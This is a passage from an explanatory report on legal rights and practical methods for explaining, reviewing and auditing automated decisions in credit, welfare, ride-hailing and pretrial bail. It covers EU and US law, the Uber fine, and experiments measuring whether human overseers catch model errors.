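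The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must give it in a concise and intelligible form, and can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to hand over the formula. The Court decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not understand them. It added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

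The Court pointed to a separate part of the same article, which lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. An applicant should therefore ask for both the explanation and a copy of her data, because a company could fully answer one request without answering the other.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Case-by-case review is a sensible compromise for companies with real secrets, but it is slow for the applicant. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour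 and this judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But the right does not cover a decision in which a caseworker really weighs a score against the file.

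Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer, the organisation using a system, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

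Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect given the older regulation. That seems too pessimistic for welfare and hiring, where a person often makes the final decision. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 didn't change its wording but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether people can already rely on it.

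### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders must give reasons for denying credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

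According to Cohen in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to send the notice. The notice must list the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. In the example above, "income" and "debt" would tell the applicant what counted against her but not that she needed 35 or 6.7.

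If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. The applicant then knows where to check for errors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had explained how these rules apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to pick reasons from its sample checklist if they didn't match the real ones. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) gives the example of "purchasing history", which the CFPB considered too vague. The lender would have to say which kind of shop, location or goods had counted against the applicant.

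In a Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms because it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the CFPB didn't dispute the conclusions of any particular document in the notice. The regulation itself still applies. The CFPB amended other parts of it with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not include refusal notices. Lenders must therefore still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but they have less federal guidance on what that means for a model with hundreds of inputs.

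From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require deployers to describe the system's role in an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days, and to tell people how to find out which types and sources of personal data it used, the law firm ZwillGen explains. People can also see and correct their data and ask for human review. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

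| Rule | What was used | Whether it is true | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Procedure and principles, for automated decisions | Copy of the person's data | Can form part of the explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | System's role and main elements of the decision | Not covered | Not expressly required |
| US credit rules | Main reasons | Name of the company behind a consumer report | Not required |
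| Colorado | System's role, with data types and sources on request | Access and correction | Not expressly required |

No rule in the table clearly requires lenders to give recourse advice, so applicants will mostly get it where lenders choose to offer it.

### Whether explanations help the people who get them

People tend to like counterfactual explanations more than ordinary reasons without learning more from them. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations predicted better than those who had seen no explanation, but no better than those who had seen ordinary reasons of the form "because you did X". They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Participants also understood explanations about categories more easily than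 explanations about quantities. This is a problem for lenders, whose main inputs are amounts of money.

Celar and Byrne (2023) found the same mismatch in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions*. However, counterfactuals helped participants more than ordinary reasons did when participants had to make the decisions themselves. This is encouraging for recourse, because a loan applicant needs to know what to do more than she needs to predict the model's decisions about other people.

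Newer work suggests that people also misjudge how much they have understood. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) interviewed people without AI expertise about two systems, one of which predicted jobseekers' employment prospects. Participants could ask any questions they wanted and received spoken answers. Their confidence rose, but they had trouble finding the information they needed and assessing their own understanding. If an office asks claimants whether an explanation was clear, they may therefore say yes even when they have misunderstood it. The office would learn more by asking them which fact decided their case.

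Explanations can also make a decision seem fairer without changing it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people an invented loan decision. An explanation made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both feelings contributed to a higher overall fairness rating. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

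People's ability to spot an unfair decision seems to depend on the kind of explanation they get. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) showed predictions of defendants' risk of reoffending to more than 160 online participants. Some explanations were better at exposing a fault in the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in a single case. An applicant who sees only her own counterfactual could easily miss that the lender treats a whole neighbourhood badly.

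These participants had no loan or freedom at stake, and they judged files that someone else had prepared. A real applicant has a stronger motive to read the letter and knows her own income and debts. She may well catch errors that an online participant could not, but only if the letter lists those figures.

### Gaming, secrecy and reassurance

An applicant who knows the rule may satisfy it without becoming a safer borrower. She could borrow €3,400 from her brother, pay off part of the registered loan and apply again. She would pass, although she would owe as much as before. Rudin answers that a good score rewards real improvement, but that is true only if the lender measures what it cares about. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) propose in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* that lenders recommend only actions that make repayment more likely. This would exclude the brother's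 loan if the lender knew about it.

Recourse can cause problems even when applicants are honest. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2024) shows that recourse often leads to more wrong decisions overall, because it moves people to the region where the model is least certain. Everyone who follows minimal advice ends up with a score of exactly 40, among the riskiest borrowers the lender accepts. A margin reduces this risk as well as the risk from updates. For large loans, the lender can also check the new applications by hand.

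Companies also worry that explanations will reveal their models to competitors. The sample letter does reveal the lender's entire cut-off, because the model has only two inputs and the letter's two routes are points on a straight line, which are enough to determine it. For a similar model with a hundred inputs, a competitor would need about a hundred such points, and more if the cut-off were curved. One letter therefore reveals little about most real models, though a company that automatically answers unlimited queries could still expose its model.

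In fraud detection, the risk that people could game the system is a good reason to hide the threshold for flagging a claim, but not the facts behind the flag. If the benefits office found a second salary from a haulage firm, it can tell the claimant so without helping anyone cheat. She needs that fact to show that the salary belongs to somebody else.

The objection that explanations pacify people is harder to answer. "Pay off €3,400" directs the applicant's attention to her own finances and away from whether debt should count so heavily. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2022) provides some experimental support for the objection. In a randomised study, John-Mathews found that choosing explanations by how users respond to them tends to favour those that are worse at exposing unfair decisions. A lender that tests its letters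 for customer satisfaction could easily favour such explanations without intending to.

A good explanation should persuade people to accept a correct refusal but not a mistaken one, so fewer complaints are not in themselves a bad sign. A lender can test its explanations by giving volunteers invented files and refusal letters, some based on a wrong figure, and comparing how many people would contest the decision in the group with correct refusals and the group with mistaken ones. The better letter produces a larger difference between the two groups, even if readers like it less.

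## Give the affected person a human who can change the decision

If a claimant learns that the office stopped her payment because of a salary from a haulage firm, she knows at once that the salary isn't hers. To get her money back, she needs someone who can look at her proof and reverse the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to such a person, but only for some decisions.

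### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Cutting off someone's earnings is similarly significant, but choosing which advertisement they see usually isn't.

An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights may depend on her country's legislation.

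She needs all three safeguards. A reviewer who never hears from her may check the same wrong salary record again and confirm the stop. If she can state her view but not contest the decision, the office can acknowledge her letter without changing anything.

Like the right to an explanation, the rule's safeguards don't apply if a caseworker really weighs the score against the file, although national law usually lets a claimant appeal against an official decision. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "accept". The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance rejects this. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, it requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use that power when warranted. The Polish job centres where managers banned overrides would not have met this requirement.

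### When a score is itself the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In one German case, a lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a large credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data and the calculation, it disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

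The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21), ruling that a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score was produced, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed it hadn't decided anything. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects.

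The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys a risk score and stops payments to every claimant who scores above 70. If it did, the provider of the score could no longer just refer claimants back to the office.

The Court didn't specify how much reliance counts as strong. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. But as with Viogén in Spain, a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't alone prove that people rely on the score. To show independence from the score, a lender needs records of the other evidence its staff considered and of cases where that evidence outweighed the score.

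PPC Land reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculates individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that had run automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In 2020, the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. One complaint was that software had disconnected drivers from the platform, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

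The article *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes four other drivers who went to court to challenge their deactivation after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers and found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had been given no chance to tell their side. In a related case, the court ordered Uber to give drivers personal data and meaningful information about some of its automated systems.

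The Dutch authority's own case concerned deactivations in which it found no human involvement. On 21 August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for incidents between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Toby Sterling reports Uber's response in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters, 2026).

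| Deactivation | The authority's finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | No human involved | Usually brief, with human review before any permanent deactivation |
| Temporary, for low ratings | No human involved | Policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions |
| Permanent, for low ratings | No human involved | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

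The courts will have to settle the factual dispute in the last row. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives a different version of Uber's answer, in which the company "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through software alone. That would describe its current practice without contradicting the authority's finding about the past.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out other years and other reasons, including suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on the number of drivers. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

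Uber's systems suspended some drivers for what seemed to be unnecessary detours. Even a brief suspension can matter to someone who lives on daily fares. A driver who had gone around a closed road could have explained the detour in a two-minute call.

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, states that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. No court has given a final ruling. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers, is also preparing a class action seeking compensation for drivers.

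### A review that can undo the decision

The drivers' cases show what a review needs. In the benefits office, it could work like this:

1. The letter that stops the payment gives a telephone number and a simple form. When the claimant objects, the office resumes the payment until the review ends.
2. A caseworker who had no part in the first decision takes over the file.
3. The reviewer opens the original tax record and calls the claimant to hear her account.
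4. The reviewer decides within ten working days.
5. If the salary belongs to somebody else, the reviewer restores the payment without needing anyone's approval.
6. The office records the reason for the reversal and sends it to the technicians who maintain the model.

The second step matters because a caseworker who has already accepted the score has a reason to defend that decision. The new reviewer should look at the evidence before seeing the score or the first caseworker's opinion.

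The GDPR generally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request under Article 22, and lets it add two more months in complicated cases. That is too long for someone whose rent is due next week, so the office has to decide quickly or keep paying the person until it decides, and preferably do both.

Suppose the office stops 1,000 payments a year and 100 of these decisions are wrong. Of the people wrongly cut off, 40 appeal, and so do 18 of the other 900. Each payment is €800 a month and each review takes half a month. If the office doesn't pay during reviews, the 40 people who were wrongly cut off wait for a total of €16,000. If it does pay, it spends €7,200 on the other 18, some of which it can recover.

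Continued payment also gives people a reason to appeal when they have no case. If 200 of the 900 did so, the office would pay out €80,000 and its reviewers would be much busier. A short deadline limits this cost by reducing what anyone can gain from a hopeless appeal.

Lifting a decision during a review is sometimes dangerous. If a passenger accuses a driver of assault, the platform can reasonably block the account at once, have a person look at the case within a day or two, and compensate the driver if the accusation proves false. For a suspected detour, it could withhold the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working.

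The reviews themselves take only 87 hours a year, at 90 minutes for each of the 58 appeals. The office can also use them to help people who never appealed. If 25 of the 40 reversals came from salaries matched by surname alone, the technicians should repair the matching, and the office should reopen every other stop that relied on it. Otherwise many of the 60 people who were wronged but didn't appeal will remain without their money.

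### Who knows about the right, and what people think of the reviewer

According to PPC Land, research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The letter announcing a decision should therefore mention the review prominently, because that is when the person needs to know about it. Even people who know about the right may lack the time or confidence to use it.

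Involving a person can also change how people see the process. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied this with a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, based on one in Amsterdam. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers. Most judged the decision-maker partly by whether a person was involved, and many wanted to know exactly which rule they had broken.

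The researchers then showed each of 223 people one of several versions of the system online. In some versions, the AI flagged an address and a civil servant decided whether to send the owner a warning. In others, the AI's result triggered the warning directly. The versions also differed in the type of model and in whether it used public records or camera footage.

Participants considered the civil servant with the AI more able, more benevolent and more honest than the AI alone. They also rated the whole process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect of their own on how honest the decision-maker seemed. But even with a civil servant, the average rating for benevolence was below the midpoint, at −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for the AI alone.

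Earlier experiments, including the 2023 loan study by Yurrita's group, found no such effect on fairness. In that study, a person supervised only the cases where the AI was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the newer result differs because the civil servant made the final decision in every case. This is plausible, but the two experiments also measured people's views differently.

These ratings don't show that an organisation's reviews work. Participants read about an invented owner and a civil servant who, according to the description, would use independent judgement. A company could write the same description of an employee who approves everything. The study also didn't test reviews after a complaint, which may feel different because the person has already suffered the effects of the decision.

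### Why reversals don't give the error rate

An office that reverses most of the decisions people appeal may seem to get most of its decisions wrong. But people don't appeal at random. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, w the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and r the share of rightly treated people who appeal. If reviewers always reach the right answer, the share of appeals that end in a reversal is

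e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

This share depends on who appeals as much as on how many decisions are wrong. Compare the office above with one that sends out vague letters, so that people can't tell whether they have a case:

| | Clear letters | Vague letters |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly stopped | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Appeals from people wrongly stopped | 40 | 15 |
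| Appeals from people rightly stopped | 18 | 35 |
| Appeals that end in a reversal | 69% | 30% |

The second office makes three times as many mistakes, but its reversal rate is less than half as high. A manager could lower the reversal rate by making the letters worse.

In 2023, insurers offering Medicare Advantage, private US health plans that mainly cover older people, denied about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, but the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials that were appealed. KFF, a US health policy organisation, published these figures in 2025.

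So the insurers reversed nearly 10% of all denials and upheld about 2% after an appeal. Nobody appealed the other 88%. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld denial was right, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. Some reversals may not show that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent a missing document with the appeal. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

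People easily confuse the reversal rate on appeal with the error rate across all decisions, as a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth shows. It concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital. The patients claim the tool has a 90% error rate because more than nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those numbers, the reversals are evidence of mistakes in fewer than one in 500 denials. The tool's true error rate may be far higher, but it can't be determined from the appeals alone. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

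Appeals also rarely reveal mistakes in the person's favour, because few claimants complain about receiving too much money. To estimate its error rate, the office needs to reinvestigate a random sample of all decisions. Reversals still help the office find out what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The current article gives people a right not to face fully automated decisions, with some exceptions. The proposal would instead list the conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. The conditions resemble today's exceptions, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention, to state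 their view and to contest the decision.

The Commission presents the package as a way to simplify the rules and make European companies more competitive. It expects the package as a whole to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The best argument for the change to Article 22 is legal certainty. An online lender that decides on thousands of small loans a day can't easily prove that automation is necessary, because employees could make the same decisions, but more slowly. It may then hire people to approve the model's results without really checking them. Borrowers might be better off if the lender automated openly and offered a good appeal.

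In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues against the change on behalf of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups. She warns that if the way a company designs its service determines what is necessary, the company can justify automation by building its business around it. Uber, for example, could have argued that instant suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers.

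Her objection is stronger because few people might appeal. A careful reviewer who looks at every case before a decision takes effect can protect people who have never heard of Article 22, while an appeal protects only those who file one. If lawmakers allow more automation, they should at least set standards for the review, such as a short deadline and continued payment where that is safe.

Another part of the package could affect whether people can prove their case. Drivers used their right to see their personal data to find out how Uber's systems had treated them. The Commission's proposal would let a company resist a request for personal data if the person wanted it for another purpose, such as an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, who conclude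 that this change would make cases like the drivers' harder to bring.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has moved away from both ideas. Its first compromise draft, from February 2026, dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to Article 22, which suggests that the changes are still excluded. According to the same summary, a company could treat a request for data as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. An ordinary request from a suspended driver would not fit that description.

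The Commission's version could still return. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and that most members of its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have so far wanted to keep the existing rules. Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission. Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies.

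## Test whether the oversight works

An office has to use cases with known answers to test whether caseworkers catch the model's mistakes. It can then measure how often they correct the model when it is wrong (the correction rate) and how often they override it when it is right (the false override rate). The office can't learn this from a record of overrides, or use appeals to determine how many of its decisions are wrong.

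### What an override rate leaves open

The share of outputs that caseworkers override is

(1 − a)d + af

where a is the model's accuracy, d the correction rate and f the false override rate. The gain from review is the difference between these two terms, but the override rate is their sum, so it counts good and bad overrides alike. In the benefits office, whose model is right in 90% of claims, the same override rate can mean very different things:

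| Correction rate | False override rate | Outputs overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0% | 8.5% | 98.5% |
| 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 89.5% |
| 0% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 81.5% |

A manager who sees only the 8.5% can't tell whether the caseworkers prevent most of the model's errors or add to them.

### Re-judge a random sample

The most direct test is to have experienced investigators decide a random sample of claims again, including claims where the first reviewer accepted the model's output. This is the test suggested earlier for comparing groups of claimants. The investigators should see the original records but not the score or the first decision. The main question is how many claims they need to review.

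The number of wrong outputs needed to estimate a correction rate p to within a margin m, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For a correction rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 93. Only one output in ten is wrong, so the office has to re-judge about 930 claims to find 93 wrong outputs. A margin of 5 points requires about 3,700 claims. The false override rate is much easier to estimate, because the same 930 claims include 837 correct outputs, enough to measure a rate of 5% to within 1.5 points.

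Checking only a few cases can be nearly worthless. The Superior Court of California (2026) commented on a review of risk assessments in San Francisco that had covered about 22 of the 8,134 carried out the year before, or 0.27%. The court put the margin of error at 20 to 21 percentage points. The imprecision comes mainly from the small number checked, since 22 assessments out of 800 would have been almost as imprecise.

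The benefits office already knows which outputs its caseworkers overrode, so it can sample overrides and acceptances separately and get a more precise estimate without re-judging more claims. Suppose it re-judges 200 of the year's 850 overrides and 700 of the 9,150 acceptances. If 94 of the 200 overrides were right, that scales up to about 400 of all 850. If 46 of the 700 accepted outputs were wrong, that scales up to about 600 of all 9,150. The correction rate is then 400 / (400 + 600) = 40%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 900 claims would give a margin of about 10 points.

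Even a few mistakes by the investigators can distort the measured correction rate. If they misjudge 2% of claims at random, a true rate of 40% will look like 35%. This is because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a few that investigators mistake for errors add noticeably to the errors caseworkers seem to have missed. Two investigators should therefore decide each claim separately, and a third should settle their disagreements.

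### Plant errors with known answers

Re-judging 930 claims at 90 minutes each takes about 1,400 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Testing with seeded errors takes less time. The office places known wrong outputs among real cases to see whether overseers catch them. Airports test their X-ray screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The benefits office could plant 93 errors in a year, about two a week. At 12 minutes each, they would take about 19 hours of the caseworkers' time, plus the work of preparing them.

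Nobody should lose money or treatment because of a test, so the office needs some safeguards:

- It uses altered copies of closed claims, so that no real person's payment depends on the answer.
- The payment system ignores these claims, and a colleague who knows about the test answers any calls or letters about them.
- The office tells the caseworker the right answer soon after she decides, and keeps the claim out of any data used to train the model.
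- Staff know in advance that such tests happen, and managers don't use the results to discipline anyone.

A hospital should be stricter still and run the test on archived scans in a separate session, because a false finding in a current patient's file could delay treatment even if somebody corrects it within the hour.

Seeded errors measure only how well caseworkers catch the kinds of mistakes the office plants. If every planted error is a salary with the wrong surname, the test won't show whether caseworkers notice missing documents. The re-judged sample is the best source of realistic errors, so an office should do at least a small one first. It should also plant errors sparingly. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and an overseer who sees that many errors may become more suspicious than she would be in ordinary work. To measure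 false overrides, the office also has to plant claims where it knows the output is right.

### Ability and readiness to object

An overseer can catch more errors either because she has become better at recognising them or because she objects to more outputs of every kind. Langer, Baum and Schlicker have proposed separating the two with signal detection theory, which researchers first applied to tasks such as watching a radar screen. A wrong output is the signal, the correction rate is the hit rate, and the false override rate is the rate of false alarms. Two numbers then describe the overseer:

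ability = z(d) − z(f)

reluctance = −[z(d) + z(f)] / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 5% becomes −1.64. The caseworkers' ability is therefore −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39, and their reluctance is 0.95. An ability of 0 would mean they override right and wrong outputs equally often.

| Caseworkers | Correction rate | False override rate | Ability | Accuracy after review |
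|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 89.5% |
| Told to object more | 70% | 19% | 1.4 | 79.9% |
| Told to object less | 19% | 1.1% | 1.4 | 90.9% |
| Given better evidence | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 93.5% |

In the second row, accuracy has dropped by almost ten points, but a manager who looked only at correction rates would think the result was very good. The third row is the best that caseworkers with this ability can do, so telling them to object more or less readily cannot raise accuracy above about 90.9%. To raise it further, the office has to improve their ability, for instance by giving them the original payslips.

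The best level of readiness to object changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose again that each error the caseworkers correct would have done five times as much harm as each one they introduce. At an ability of 1.4, they should object much more often, correcting 61% of the errors and overturning 13% of the correct outputs. This would reduce harm by about 1,850 units a year, compared with 1,550 now, even though accuracy would fall.

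These calculations assume that the evidence for right and for wrong outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true in a real office. They still help staff and managers interpret a change in the two rates. If both rise after a training course, the course has probably made staff more suspicious without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

### Does the score help the person at all?

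An office may also want to know whether a caseworker decides better with the score than without it. The cleanest test is to show her the score in a random half of cases. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, a score for people who have just been arrested. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either a signature bond, a promise to return, or cash bail, which the person must pay to get out.

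Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score for every eligible case but printed it for the hearing only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that prosecutors couldn't manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment was practically random. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family.

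Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation, and in 30.1% when the judge did not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have happened without it. An office that counts every agreement as reliance on the model greatly overestimates that reliance. It could avoid this mistake by hiding the score in some cases for comparison.

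### Outcomes that nobody saw

To judge accuracy, the researchers needed to know who would have committed a new crime after release on a signature bond. For people who got cash bail, nobody could observe this. Random assignment gets around the problem, as the counts in Imai and colleagues' preliminary data show:

| | Score not shown | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
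| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail, unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

1. Some share s of all arrested people would commit no new crime after a signature bond. Because of the lottery, s is the same in both groups, apart from chance.
2. These people either got a signature bond, where the court could see that they stayed out of trouble, or got cash bail that they didn't need.
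3. Needless bail therefore makes up s − 52.4% of cases without the score and s − 53.1% with it. Whatever s is, the score reduced needless bail by 0.7 points.
4. The other kind of error, a signature bond followed by a new crime, is visible in the table. It fell by 1.1 points.

When the two are added together, the judge's mistake rate was a little under two percentage points lower with the score. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so this could easily be chance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) also found no significant improvement when they used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between the people in each group. The interim data don't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

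The trial had no group where the score decided alone, but the researchers could still estimate a best and worst case for how well it would have done. When the score recommended bail and the judge chose a signature bond, they could see what happened next. They couldn't see the outcome of a signature bond when the score recommended one but the judge set bail, as in 89 of the 943 cases without a printed score. For the worst case, they can assume that all of these people would have committed a crime, and for the best case, that none would.

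Even with this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to significantly more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. The judge's decisions were clearly better if one needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the data didn't show which was better, and at no ratio was the score alone shown to be better. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

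Although the judge outperformed the score, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it in the right cases. The analysis covers only one judge, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), so the result might differ in another courtroom.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. The score influenced decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the score, compared with 58% when it didn't. But 28% of the group with scores committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% of the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

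Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the score may be poor at identifying who will miss court. Greiner suggested in the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm was too harsh and that recalibrating it could help. Raising the threshold for recommending bail would reduce needless bail, but it wouldn't make the score better at separating risky people from safe ones.

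The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a lenient decision but not after a stricter one. The accuracy analysis counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime after a signature bond, even if they would have committed the same crime after paying bail. A court could therefore become more accurate by this measure without preventing any crime. An office that can observe the harm it wants to prevent should measure that harm as well as accuracy.

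Dane County didn't wait for these results. It planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). To keep learning, a county could withhold the score in a random tenth of cases until the results arrive.

### Watch what changes after launch

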